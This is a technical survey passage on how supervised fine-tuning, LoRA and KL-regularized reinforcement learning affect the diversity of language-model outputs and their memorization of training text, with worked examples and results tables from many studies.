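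Low loss on the training texts does not guarantee this. In the example, the model that fits the training texts perfectly has the lowest possible training loss, but KL(target‖model) is infinite because the model never generates the third and fourth sentences. The bound also weakens as texts get longer. An average excess of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over a 100-token review, which is enough to make the bound useless. The CodeNet result is therefore supported only by measurement.

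### Rare patterns and forgetting

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, attribute the loss of diversity to the neglect of rare patterns in the fine-tuning data and the forgetting of alternatives learned in pretraining. Both occur in the worked example. The four training texts do not include the third and fourth sentences, so a model that fits the texts perfectly gives those sentences zero probability, even though the base model could produce them.

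They tested six models with between 8 and 14 billion parameters, three of which had only been pretrained. The main fine-tuning corpus was Alpaca, a general collection of instructions with example answers, so the attribute was roughly "answers an instruction as Alpaca does". The test prompts asked for story continuations or gave short writing tasks. They measured variety by self-BLEU among answers to the same prompt, where lower means more varied, and had a language model grade quality from 0 to 5. The results for Mistral-12B, one of the three models that had only been pretrained, are typical.

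| Training of Mistral-12B | Stories: self-BLEU | Stories: quality | Short tasks: self-BLEU | Short tasks: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 11.4 | 3.9 | 12.7 | 3.8 |
| Cross-entropy | 22.5 | 4.8 | 44.5 | 4.2 |
| Focal loss | 16.8 | 4.7 | 29.3 | 4.1 |
| GEM | 14.3 | 4.6 | 27.7 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 12.7 | 4.6 | 21.2 | 4.0 |

Fine-tuning with ordinary cross-entropy improved quality and reduced diversity in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and task. The exception was Qwen-3-8B on stories, where the base model still attempted step-by-step reasoning instead of telling the story because of its earlier training.

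The other three losses change how much each training step adjusts the model. GEM, the method of Li and colleagues, takes the model's current probabilities, raises each to the power 1/β for some β below 1, and rescales them to sum to one. This sharpened copy determines how much each wrong token loses. With β = 0.7, the value in their main experiments, the changes in the four-token example become −0.46, −0.31, +0.83 and −0.06. The most likely wrong token loses more than under cross-entropy, and the least likely token loses less. As β approaches zero, only the model's top choice loses anything, and training stops once the right token is the most likely.

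Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that GEM amounts to ordinary cross-entropy training of the sharpened copy. At the end of training the copy matches the corpus, so the model is flatter than the corpus. Trained on the four texts, the model would end with probabilities of 0.68 and 0.32 instead of 0.75 and 0.25, which raises the effective number only from 1.6 to 1.8. The third and fourth sentences would still have a probability of zero. With unlimited data from exact conditioning, GEM would produce an effective number of 3.2 rather than 2.7, making the model too varied. Its practical benefit presumably comes from the variety it preserves before training stops.

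Focal loss deals with rare patterns by giving less weight to tokens that the model already predicts well. If p is the model's probability for the right token, it multiplies the cross-entropy push by

g(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γ p (1 − p)^(γ−1) ln p.

With γ = 2, the weight is about 0.03 when p is 0.9 and about 1.2 when p is 0.2, so most of the training effort goes to tokens the model still gets wrong. Klypa and Cherednichenko's method, TOFU, multiplies GEM's push by this weight. It calculates the weight from the original probabilities because the sharpened ones would give the hardest tokens too much weight.

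Focal loss and GEM each improve diversity, which Klypa and Cherednichenko take as support for the two causes they propose. This support is indirect, because both losses also discourage the model from becoming very confident, and that alone would make its output more varied, regardless of what had narrowed it. Evidence on forgetting is mixed. On two tests of factual knowledge, models trained with GEM or TOFU did about as well as those trained with cross-entropy. But when Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, its average score on six benchmarks fell by 1.5 points under cross-entropy and by 0.3 under GEM.

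Whether the added variety is useful depends on the task. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, GEM raised the entropy of the model's output from 0.42 to 0.76. The share of programming problems that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts rose from 75.5% to 82.5%, while its success without repeated sampling hardly changed. In mathematics, Chen, Liu and Meng (2026) found in *SED-SFT* that GEM was less accurate than cross-entropy, averaging 40.9% against 43.3% over eight benchmarks, and 20.6% against 22.3% on a smaller model. Many tokens in a calculation have only one right value, so they propose encouraging variety only at positions where the model gives several plausible continuations. On a set of competition problems, this produced more varied output than GEM, as measured by self-BLEU (35.6 against 38.5, where lower means more varied), and it lost less accuracy on average.

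### Two different comparisons

The two accounts measure diversity against different standards. Klypa and Cherednichenko compare a fine-tuned model with its base model, whereas Skobelev and colleagues compare it with the population that supplied the training texts. Both can be right about the same model, because a model can match a narrow corpus perfectly and still produce a narrow range of outputs. Suppose one reviewer supplies the whole corpus and writes the first sentence 75% of the time and the second 25%. With enough data, a fine-tuned model will match that reviewer and have a collision ratio of 1, but its effective number will be 1.6, against 2.7 for exact conditioning. This reconciliation is an inference from the two sets of results, since neither group measured a model against both standards.

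The training data also differ. Each survey question came with many people's answers, so the training texts showed how much people disagree. An instruction corpus like Alpaca generally supplies one answer per instruction, so a model has to learn from other instructions how varied its answers should be. The self-BLEU scores alone don't show whether a fine-tuned model's answers were less varied than those people or systems might have written.

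Standard supervised fine-tuning made three of the four models in the survey experiment more varied, so Klypa and Cherednichenko go too far in calling the loss of diversity an "inherent characteristic" of it. Those models had already been through instruction tuning, which may have narrowed them. The effect of fine-tuning on diversity depends on how varied the model is at the start and how varied the corpus is.

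### Narrowing from one training stage to the next

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) traces the narrowing through the several rounds of further training that assistants go through. The researchers used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after every stage. They generated 16 outputs for each prompt across 15 tasks and used embeddings to measure how far apart the outputs were in meaning.

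One line of models, Think, began with supervised fine-tuning on 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models. A second line, Instruct, started from the fine-tuned Think model and continued training on 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Both lines then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs.

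| Change in diversity, as a share of the base model's | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62% | −38% |
| Direct preference optimization | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |
| Diversity left at the end | 38% | 34% |

The Instruct figure for supervised fine-tuning reflects a partial recovery of diversity. The Think model had lost 62% of the base model's diversity, and fine-tuning it again on broader data recovered about two-fifths of that loss. We would expect this if fine-tuning moves a model's diversity toward that of its corpus, whether the model starts out more or less diverse. However, the two corpora also differed in format and content, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of breadth. A third model line, which skipped both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, kept 93% of the base model's diversity but was much less accurate.

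The model's outputs collapsed in diversity of meaning, which measures of wording did not detect. On a story-writing task, the Think model's score on the length-corrected distinct-n measure rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The stories varied in wording but were much the same in content. Preventing the model from reasoning before it answered did not restore the diversity, so the narrowing was in the weights and not in the format of the answers.

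Some of the narrowing is desirable because it comes from the model making fewer mistakes. To separate this from excess narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct outputs alone. Discarding the base model's wrong answers conditions its output exactly on correctness, so their comparison is close to the right test for excess narrowing. The result varied greatly between tasks. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the lost diversity was also missing among correct answers. The figure was 57–64% in mathematics, 38% on one set of programming problems and under 10% on another.

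Creative writing has no correct answers to check against, so this method cannot separate good narrowing from bad. On the story-writing task, the base model produced about 6.9 effectively different stories out of 16, while the fully trained Think and Instruct models produced about 2.6. A language model judge preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time.

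## How fine-tuned models come to repeat their training text

A loss of diversity does not prove that a model is copying, because its stories can resemble one another without resembling anything in the training data. A model copies a passage when it gives a high probability to every token in it. Because the probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, copying can appear suddenly during training. Suppose a model has written the opening of a training review and gives each of the review's next 20 tokens a probability of 0.5. It reproduces all 20 about once in a million attempts. At 0.9 per token, it does so 12% of the time, and at 0.99, 82% of the time.

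Whether a model repeats the passage also depends on how the program picks tokens. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so it reproduces the passage every time if the correct token is the most likely one at all 20 positions. A probability of 0.51 per token is enough for this, but random sampling at that probability would almost never produce the whole passage.

### Repeated passes over a small corpus

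An epoch is one pass through the corpus. Once a model has learned what the training texts have in common, further improvement on them comes increasingly from details that occur in only one text. Loss on unseen text (validation loss) eventually stops falling and often starts to rise, while training loss keeps falling toward zero. Developers commonly stop training when validation loss is lowest, which one might expect to prevent most copying.

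Stopping fine-tuning when validation perplexity is lowest is often too late to prevent memorization, as Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) found in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*. They fine-tuned models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters on up to 5,000 examples for up to eight epochs. After each epoch, they gave the model 12, 16 or 20 tokens from a training example and counted the example as memorized if greedy decoding produced the next 20 tokens exactly. Memorization rose steeply in the first few epochs, often before perplexity on unseen text reached its lowest value. This is likely because validation loss is an average, so a model can still be learning general patterns from most of the corpus after it has stored the easiest texts.

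Larger models memorized more, and two countermeasures helped:

| Share of examples memorized | No countermeasure | Early stopping on overlap | Penalty in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 12.2% | 5.5% | 3.7% |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 21.8% | 9.8% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 25.7% | 11.6% | 7.4% |

Early stopping on overlap ends training when the model's continuations share too many runs of four to six tokens with the training text, because this overlap usually rises before the model can reproduce a whole passage. Alternatively, a penalty can be applied to word sequences that the model has become much more confident about than the original model was. This keeps the model closer to its starting point where copying begins. Averaged over six models, task performance was 7.8% below its best with early stopping and 5.0% below with the penalty.

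These rates come from a severe test, since ordinary prompts do not begin with a dozen tokens from a training example. Medical text and lists of names were among the riskiest categories of training data, probably because they reuse templates, while reviews and news were among the safest. A model fine-tuned on film reviews may therefore copy less than the averages suggest.

*Democratizing AI* (2025) reports a much sharper difference between model sizes. After six passes over the training documents, models with 1 to 13 billion parameters had memorized less than 1% of them on average, while two 70-billion-parameter Llama models had memorized 47% and 67%. These percentages are not comparable with Slack and Al Moubayed's, which count 20-token continuations rather than documents. A 405-billion-parameter model had memorized over 10% of the control documents before the experiment, which shows why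 a copying test needs a measurement from before fine-tuning.

Task scores can stay high while a model memorizes its training text. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), 20 epochs of training at a low learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) raised perplexity on the test answers to 16, but accuracy stayed above 70%. Memorization can also accompany better performance. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes 7-billion-parameter models trained on worked solutions to reasoning problems. After 16 epochs, a model's top prediction matched nearly every token of the training solutions, whether it had trained on 200 solutions or 3,200. Validation loss rose, yet repeating a small dataset gave better results on reasoning tasks than a single pass over a larger one. A reasoning benchmark checks the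 final answer, so a model can lose many ways of wording a solution without scoring lower, though someone who wants varied prose would notice the loss.

### Duplicates and strings without a pattern

If a text appears 20 times in a corpus, training adjusts the model toward it 20 times as often per epoch as toward a text that appears once. *FictionalQA* (2025), in its review of earlier work, calls the effect of repetition on memorization the most widely corroborated result in the field, and adds that larger models need fewer repetitions to memorize a text.

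Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, tested the effect of duplication while keeping corpus size fixed. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on scientific papers for ten epochs, replacing some papers with extra copies of others. They then ran a plagiarism detector on 1,000 texts sampled from the model. With 20 copies of each paper, or 200 exposures over training, the detected rate of paraphrase plagiarism passed 50%. With five or more copies, some outputs were almost identical to a training text.

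*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) finds that, during the pretraining of the Pythia models, updates from other data make a model forget duplicated sequences, which is why such sequences need so many repetitions to be memorized. A small, uniform attribute corpus presumably causes less of this forgetting, because it contains little other text and that text is similar.

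A model can learn a string without a pattern, such as a random account number, only by memorizing it. Tan and colleagues planted random eight-digit identifiers as secrets in a fine-tuning corpus of questions about fictitious employees. Each secret takes 26.4 bits to specify. They trained the model for three epochs and measured how many of each secret's bits it had stored.

| Times the secret appears in the corpus | Bits stored, out of 26.4 | Implied chance of producing the secret |
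|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | about 1 in 4 million |
| 4 | 18.9 | about 1 in 180 |
| 16 | 23.8 | about 1 in 6 |

The last column is calculated from the second, since each missing bit halves the probability that the model produces the secret. After four appearances, 7.5 bits are still missing, so the probability is about 1 in 2^7.5, or 1 in 180. A model can therefore have memorized most of a secret and still rarely reveal it when prompted once.

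Memorization can concentrate next-token probability on a single token. In an example from Segal, Elovici and Shabtai (2026), *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility*, a base model gives ten possible tokens a probability of 0.1 each, but after fine-tuning it gives one of them 0.91 and the others 0.01 each. Their defence combines two models fine-tuned on separate texts and pulls most of the token probabilities back toward the base model's. It made training text much harder to extract but hardly changed the accuracy of next-token predictions on unseen text. Much of what enables a fine-tuned model to copy may therefore be unnecessary for the task, although they did not test whether the defence would preserve an attribute such as an author's style.

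### How much an update can hold

Another way to limit copying is to limit the size of the update. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds a product of two much smaller matrices:

W + (a/r)BA.

W has d_out rows and d_in columns, B has d_out rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d_in columns. The rank r is a small number such as 16, and a is a fixed scale. Training changes only A and B, which together contain r(d_in + d_out) numbers. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank of 16 means training 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.8% as many.

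Tan and colleagues measured how much such an update can store by training it on their random 704-bit sequences, increasing the number of sequences until the total stored levelled off. A rank-16 LoRA stored about 620,000 bits from 2,048 sequences and 653,000 from 8,192, so it was close to full. The table gives their results for a model with 2.2 million parameters after 256,000 training steps. The last column is the total capacity divided by 704.

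| What training changes | Trained numbers | Bits per trained number | Capacity in random sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 2.2 million | 3.95 | about 12,400 |
| LoRA, all layers, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 | about 950 |
| LoRA, MLP layers, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 | about 167 |
| LoRA, all layers, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.99 | about 157 |
| LoRA, attention layers, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 | about 106 |
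| LoRA, all layers, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 | about 42 |
| Prompt tuning | 36,000 | 0.19 | about 10 |

LoRA stores less information than full fine-tuning mainly because it trains fewer parameters. Each parameter also holds less, at 2.0 to 3.4 bits against 3.95 for full fine-tuning. Updates to the MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately, stored 1.5 times as much per parameter as updates to the attention layers, which combine information from different positions. Prompt tuning, which trains a set of vectors placed in front of the input, stored very little.

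A very small update could hold almost no training text. A steering vector for a model whose activations have 4,096 entries contains 4,096 trained numbers. At 4 bits per number, it would hold 16,384 bits, or about 23 random sequences of 64 tokens. This estimate is only illustrative, because nobody in these experiments trained such a vector and 4 bits is roughly the rate for full fine-tuning. At the rate for prompt tuning, which also trains vectors, the same 4,096 numbers would hold just one sequence.

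LoRA updates in common use are far bigger. Tan and colleagues estimate that a rank-16 LoRA on a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million trained parameters, which at 2 bits each can store 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes. If the base model needed 1,000 bits to encode a film review, the update would have room for 80,000 reviews. Most attribute corpora are far smaller than that, so limited capacity alone will not stop a LoRA of this size from memorizing its corpus.

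The training method helps determine how much of the capacity a model uses. Tan and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, on the same rank-4 LoRA. GRPO has the model write several answers to each question and makes the rewarded ones more likely, so the model never trains on the reference answer directly. Both methods trained the model on 2,000 three-digit addition problems and raised its accuracy from 77% to about 94%.

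Training reduces the number of bits needed to encode the answers. The researchers estimated how much the model had stored about particular examples by subtracting the reduction on unseen answers from the reduction on the training answers. They then subtracted the same difference for models trained on other additions, in case one set of answers was easier. Supervised training had stored about 193 bits in total and GRPO about 57. Even the larger figure is only a tenth of a bit per example, because a model that can add can work out the answers without memorizing them.

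The difference was much clearer for the planted secrets, none of which the model memorized when trained with GRPO. The model never produced a correct eight-digit identifier, so it never received a reward for one. GRPO can still reinforce text that the model already writes often, including text memorized in pretraining, but it cannot directly teach the model a string that it never produces.

### Whether LoRA copies less in practice

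Wang and Li repeated their duplication experiment with a rank-16 LoRA, and the plagiarism rate stayed near zero even with 20 copies of each paper. The rate also stayed near zero when they used LoRA on larger GPT-2 models, whereas larger models copied more under full fine-tuning. A looser test based on similarity of meaning showed the same pattern. On a corpus of medical conversations, fewer than five outputs from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with LoRA passed the threshold for strong similarity to a training text.

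A lack of capacity is an unlikely explanation. Duplication leaves fewer distinct texts to store, so it should have made memorization easier. Tan and colleagues' results also show that LoRA can memorize with a similar number of exposures. After about 160 passes over 800 random sequences, a rank-1 LoRA on a half-billion-parameter model had stored 98% of their information. But that LoRA covered every linear layer, and its learning rate was 15 times Wang and Li's. Wang and Li updated only the attention layers, which stored much less in the capacity experiments. Their LoRA may have been far from memorizing its corpus.

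Wang and Li report one learning rate for all their methods, so they may have compared strongly trained full models with lightly trained LoRA ones. They argue that LoRA lost little task performance, but the evidence on the medical corpus is weak. GPT-2's overlap with the reference answers went from 0.081 to 0.084 with full fine-tuning and to at most 0.082 with LoRA, so neither method taught it much by that measure.

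Their copying test is also mild, because they let each model write freely from a start marker, whereas Slack and Al Moubayed supplied the beginning of a training text. Wang and Li acknowledge that stronger extraction methods might recover more. Segal and colleagues point to one attack that distinguishes a LoRA's training texts from other texts with a score of about 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An attacker can therefore often tell that a text was in the corpus even if the model never repeats it. For steering, the evidence supports only the conclusion that LoRA with moderate settings copies much less than full fine-tuning at the same learning rate.

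### Earlier skills and variety under LoRA

The evidence that LoRA preserves a model's earlier skills is stronger, partly because several groups have tested it. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, choosing the learning rate separately for each. They measured forgetting by the average score on three tests of common sense and school science. After training on programming instructions, the fully fine-tuned model scored 0.414 and a rank-64 LoRA scored 0.509.

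Part of that advantage came from the model learning less. After four epochs, the rank-64 model solved 42% of the test programming problems, while the fully fine-tuned model solved 50%. Raising the rank to 256 closed the gap, and the model still forgot less than the fully fine-tuned one. In mathematics, however, the rank-256 model forgot almost as much as the fully fine-tuned model (0.567 against 0.559 after 16 epochs), and full fine-tuning gave the better balance of learning and forgetting.

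*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compares small text classifiers trained with each method to equal accuracy on a new task. The LoRA models generally forgot less, but at high learning rates they could forget more. This happened when training added strong directions to the weight matrices that the pretrained weights lacked, and weakening these directions afterwards reduced forgetting without hurting the new skill. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compares LoRA with five other methods that train few parameters. LoRA forgot least in nine of twelve settings, but it forgot most in one of the other three, which used an unusually high learning rate. LoRA therefore generally protects earlier skills, but training only a few parameters can still damage those skills badly if each step is too large.

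There is less evidence on diversity. Biderman and colleagues sampled 50 solutions to each programming problem. The base model wrote the most distinct solutions, the fully fine-tuned model the fewest, and the LoRA model fell in between. LoRA's extra variety was not obviously useful. When the researchers sampled at a higher temperature, the fully fine-tuned model solved more problems than the rank-256 LoRA model if both had fewer than 64 attempts per problem, and the two were level with more attempts.

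None of these studies used an attribute such as sentiment or style. A model can still learn a corpus's subject matter from a small update, as happened with Shi and colleagues' adapters, because learning to write about films takes far less capacity than storing the reviews.

### High scores with little copying

A fine-tuned model can also imitate a corpus very well without reciting it. The best evidence comes from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), in which people and models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. The 28 human writers came from leading US creative writing programmes. They and the models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same prompt, which contained 20 sample passages by the author, a description of the author's style and a summary of the new passage's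 intended content.

For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the author's complete works. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o summarize each one. They trained each copy to write the passages from their summaries. Training lasted one epoch for four authors with large bodies of work and three epochs for the others. They left the original of each test passage out of the training data.

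The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. To judge stylistic fidelity, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to it.

| Stylistic fidelity | Prompting: odds ratio | Prompting: AI chosen | Fine-tuning: odds ratio | Fine-tuning: AI chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert readers | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
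| General readers | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

The odds ratio divides the odds that readers chose an AI passage by the odds that they chose a human one. In a choice between two passages, this is the square of the ordinary odds. A ratio of 8.16 therefore means that the AI passage won 74% of the time, and not 89% as one might assume. (The percentages for fine-tuning are the study's own, and those for prompting follow from the ratios.)

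Judgments of writing quality moved the same way but less far, and the experts' ratio rose from 0.13 to 1.87. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports a similar reversal, in which experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases when models were prompted, but preferred AI writing in 62% after fine-tuning.

The study's supplement lists the share of each fine-tuned model's passage that consisted of phrases found in the author's books. It ran from zero for five authors to 10.2% for Kazuo Ishiguro, with a median of 3.6%. Most of the matches were short. Ishiguro's 10.2% came from four phrases averaging five words, and some of the matching words were already in the summary the model had to follow. The longest matches were probably in the Colson Whitehead passage, where two phrases accounted for 30 words.

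Copying cannot explain the readers' preferences in general. On stylistic fidelity, 29 of the 30 fine-tuned models won more than half of their comparisons with human writers, including at least four of the five models with no measured overlap.

The overlap figures probably understate how often the models copied. When a model regurgitated an author's text, the researchers discarded the output and generated another, though they describe this as rare. They also had GPT-4o correct grammar and awkward phrasing, which could have altered copied wording. The figures cover one filtered and edited passage per author, so they do not measure how often an unfiltered model would copy.

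They also lack a human baseline, which the human imitations of the same authors would have provided. The four authors whose models trained for only one epoch show why one is needed. Their overlap averaged 6.4%, against 3.5% for the rest, even though fewer passes over the training text should have meant less copying. The most likely explanation is that these authors have written more, so their work contains more phrases to match by chance. With only four passages, the difference could also be random variation.

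The study did not measure diversity, so a model might have imitated its author convincingly while writing nearly the same passage every time. Low overlap with the fine-tuning corpus also does not rule out copying from elsewhere. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that fine-tuning can also make a model reproduce books it memorized in pretraining.

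## Fine-tuning toward a score with a penalty for leaving the original model

Reinforcement-learning methods such as GRPO train a model on its own outputs, so they need only a way to score text. A classifier or another program gives each output y a reward R(y), and training makes the outputs with above-average rewards more likely. Developers may have trained the classifier on an attribute corpus, but they don't train the generator on that corpus.

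The reward alone gives no reason to keep the outputs varied. In the worked example, a model that always writes the first positive sentence gets the same perfect yes-or-no reward as exact conditioning. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model:

J(π) = average of R(y) over outputs of π − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

In practice, the training program subtracts β log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] from the reward for each output y, where π is the model in training, π_ref is the base model and β sets the weight of the penalty. An output therefore loses reward if the model in training is more likely to write it than the base model is.

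### The optimum and the effect of β

The model that maximizes J has a simple formula:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives R(y) = β log [π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this into J gives

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*. Training with the penalty therefore fits π to the target π* by minimizing the divergence in its mode-seeking direction.

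Z cancels when two outputs are compared:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] · exp([R(y₁) − R(y₂)]/β).

At β = 0.01, a reward gap of 0.1 between two outputs multiplies their relative odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. At β = 0.001, a common setting, the same gap multiplies them by e¹⁰⁰, or more than 10⁴³. Two outputs with equal rewards keep their base-model probability ratio at every β.

With a yes-or-no reward, every positive text gets the same multiplier, e^(1/β). The multiplier of 4 in the worked example corresponds to a β of about 0.72. As β falls toward zero, the target distribution approaches exact conditioning, and at β = 0.1 only about 0.02% of the output is negative. But the same β has different effects on different base models. Dymetman calculates that getting 90% positive output requires a β of 0.23 if the base model is positive 10% of the time, but 0.45 if it is positive half the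 time. He considers the desired share of positive output a clearer setting than β, which can be calculated from it.

Graded rewards behave differently. Suppose a classifier scores the four positive sentences at 0.90, 0.92, 0.95 and 0.99, and all negative text at 0.05.

| Target distribution | Yes-or-no reward, β = 0.1 | Graded, β = 0.1 | Graded, β = 0.02 | Graded, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
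| Positive sentence 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.001 |
| Positive sentence 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.005 |
| Positive sentence 3 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Positive sentence 4 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| Effective number of outputs | 2.7 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| KL from the base model, in nats | 1.61 | 1.64 | 2.93 | 4.29 |

At β = 0.01, the base model's rarest positive sentence makes up 94% of the output because its score is 0.04 higher than the next best. Such a small gap may reflect a quirk of the classifier rather than a real difference in sentiment. Rounding the scores to yes or no before training would restore the proportions in the first column.

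### Training toward an explicit target

Khalifa et al. trace the KL penalty in text generation to Jaques et al. (2017) and Ziegler et al. (2019). In their own method, they first define the target distribution and then train a model to match it. For a yes-or-no attribute, the target is the original model's distribution conditioned exactly on that attribute.

The training program samples an output y and raises its probability, weighting the update by p(y)/q(y), where p is the target and q is the model that produced the sample. Suppose the model writes the first positive sentence 80% of the time and the fourth 1% of the time, while exact conditioning requires 50% and 5%. The weights are 0.625 and 5, so the fourth sentence gets eight times the weight of the first each time it is sampled. A yes-or-no reward would treat the two sentences alike. On average, the weighted updates reduce KL(p‖q), so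 the fit is mass-covering. Khalifa and colleagues measured diversity across samples with self-BLEU and within each text by repetition, and reported better diversity than strong baselines.

Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*, extended the method to models that respond to prompts. Each prompt has its own target, so the program also has to estimate each target's normalizing constant. In one experiment, they trained a small translation model to write numbers as digits in French, as in "2 chats" instead of "deux chats". It did so in 0.6% of translations before training and about 70% afterwards, with almost no loss of translation quality.

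Training on the reward alone also made the model include the digits, but it put them all at the end of the translation. With a KL penalty, the model stayed close to the original and failed to learn the task. The penalty's weight, β, was adjusted automatically during training, so a smaller fixed value might have worked better.

The same researchers report that their method preserved diversity in summaries and Python code, while the reward-based methods made summaries less diverse. For summaries, though, they measured distinct-2 only within a single text, not across several summaries of the same article.

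### Whether the objective itself is to blame

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues argue that a model can lose diversity because the optimal solution to the training problem is itself less diverse. When rewards are graded and β is small, the target distribution is concentrated on the top-scoring outputs, as in the last column of the table. When two answers have the same reward, one that the base model rarely gives stays rare relative to one that it gives often, and lowering β doesn't change this.

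Reversing the penalty to KL(π_ref‖π) does not solve either problem. The optimum becomes

π*(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y)),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Equal rewards again leave the base-model ratios unchanged. In the example with graded scores, the fourth sentence gets 96% of the output at β = 0.01, slightly more than under the usual penalty. Nor does this penalty turn training into a mass-covering fit: GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, its gradient is not that of a mass-covering fit to any fixed target.

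*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) makes the opposite claim, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. It proves that the optimum gives a nonzero probability to every output the base model can produce. This guarantee is very weak, because a nonzero probability can still be tiny. In the last column of the table, for example, the first sentence has a probability of about 0.001.

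GX-Chen and colleagues propose a correction to the reward, called mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). It picks a threshold for a good reward and, among the outputs that reach it, takes the one most likely under the base model as the anchor z. Every other good output then gets the reward

R(z) + β [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)].

The bonus exactly cancels the base model's preference for z. With a yes-or-no reward and β = 0.1, the fourth sentence in the worked example would get 1 + 0.1 × ln 10, or about 1.23, and the first would get 1. The target then gives each of the four sentences a probability of almost exactly 0.25.

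This uniform distribution is more varied than the one produced by exact conditioning, but further from the base model. That suits a chemist who wants many different candidate molecules. For prose, overriding the base model's probabilities could make strange text more likely if the reward doesn't account for plausibility or fluency.

In the simplest test, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had to pick 1 or 2 at random and got the same reward for either answer. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one run ended up giving only one of the answers, usually 1, which the base model preferred. With MARA, many runs gave the two answers about equally often.

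In the second test, a 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained on ordinary chat requests and then generated ten answers to each of a set of creative prompts. A separate reward model graded the answers.

| Training | Reward from separate model | Diversity of wording | Diversity of meaning | Distinct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.0 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 4.0 |
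| RLOO, a similar method | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.9 |
| MARA, usual penalty | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.1 |
| MARA, reversed penalty | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.6 |

MARA increased the reward and the variety of wording, but its answers were still closer in meaning to one another than the base model's were. The number of distinct answers has a standard error of about 0.25, so only the reversed penalty shows a noticeable gain.

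In drug discovery, MARA raised the number of unique high-scoring molecules found within a fixed budget from 6,569 to 6,834 on one task and from 5,433 to 5,635 on another. At a stricter threshold, the gains were 11–12%, but they disappeared or reversed under some other algorithm settings. Broader measures of structural variety did not consistently improve.

### Models that cannot reach the target

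Dymetman accepts the same formula for the optimum but questions whether a real model can reach it. When the reward is yes-or-no, he thinks the small-β target, which is exact conditioning, is the right one. But a model may have no setting of its weights that reproduces this target and many that produce a single positive text over and over.

Suppose training can reach only two models. One always writes the first positive sentence. The other writes all four in the right proportions but still produces negative text 2% of the time. The first model's average reward is 0.02 higher, but it is 2.30 nats from the base model, compared with 1.48 for the second. The repetitive model therefore has the higher J when 0.02 is greater than 0.82β, or when β is below about 0.024. If β is low enough, even a small advantage in reward outweighs a large loss of variety.

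Dymetman demonstrates the effect with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, which is true of 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The model being trained receives only the previous token as input, so it picks the last token without access to the first. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on just one of them.

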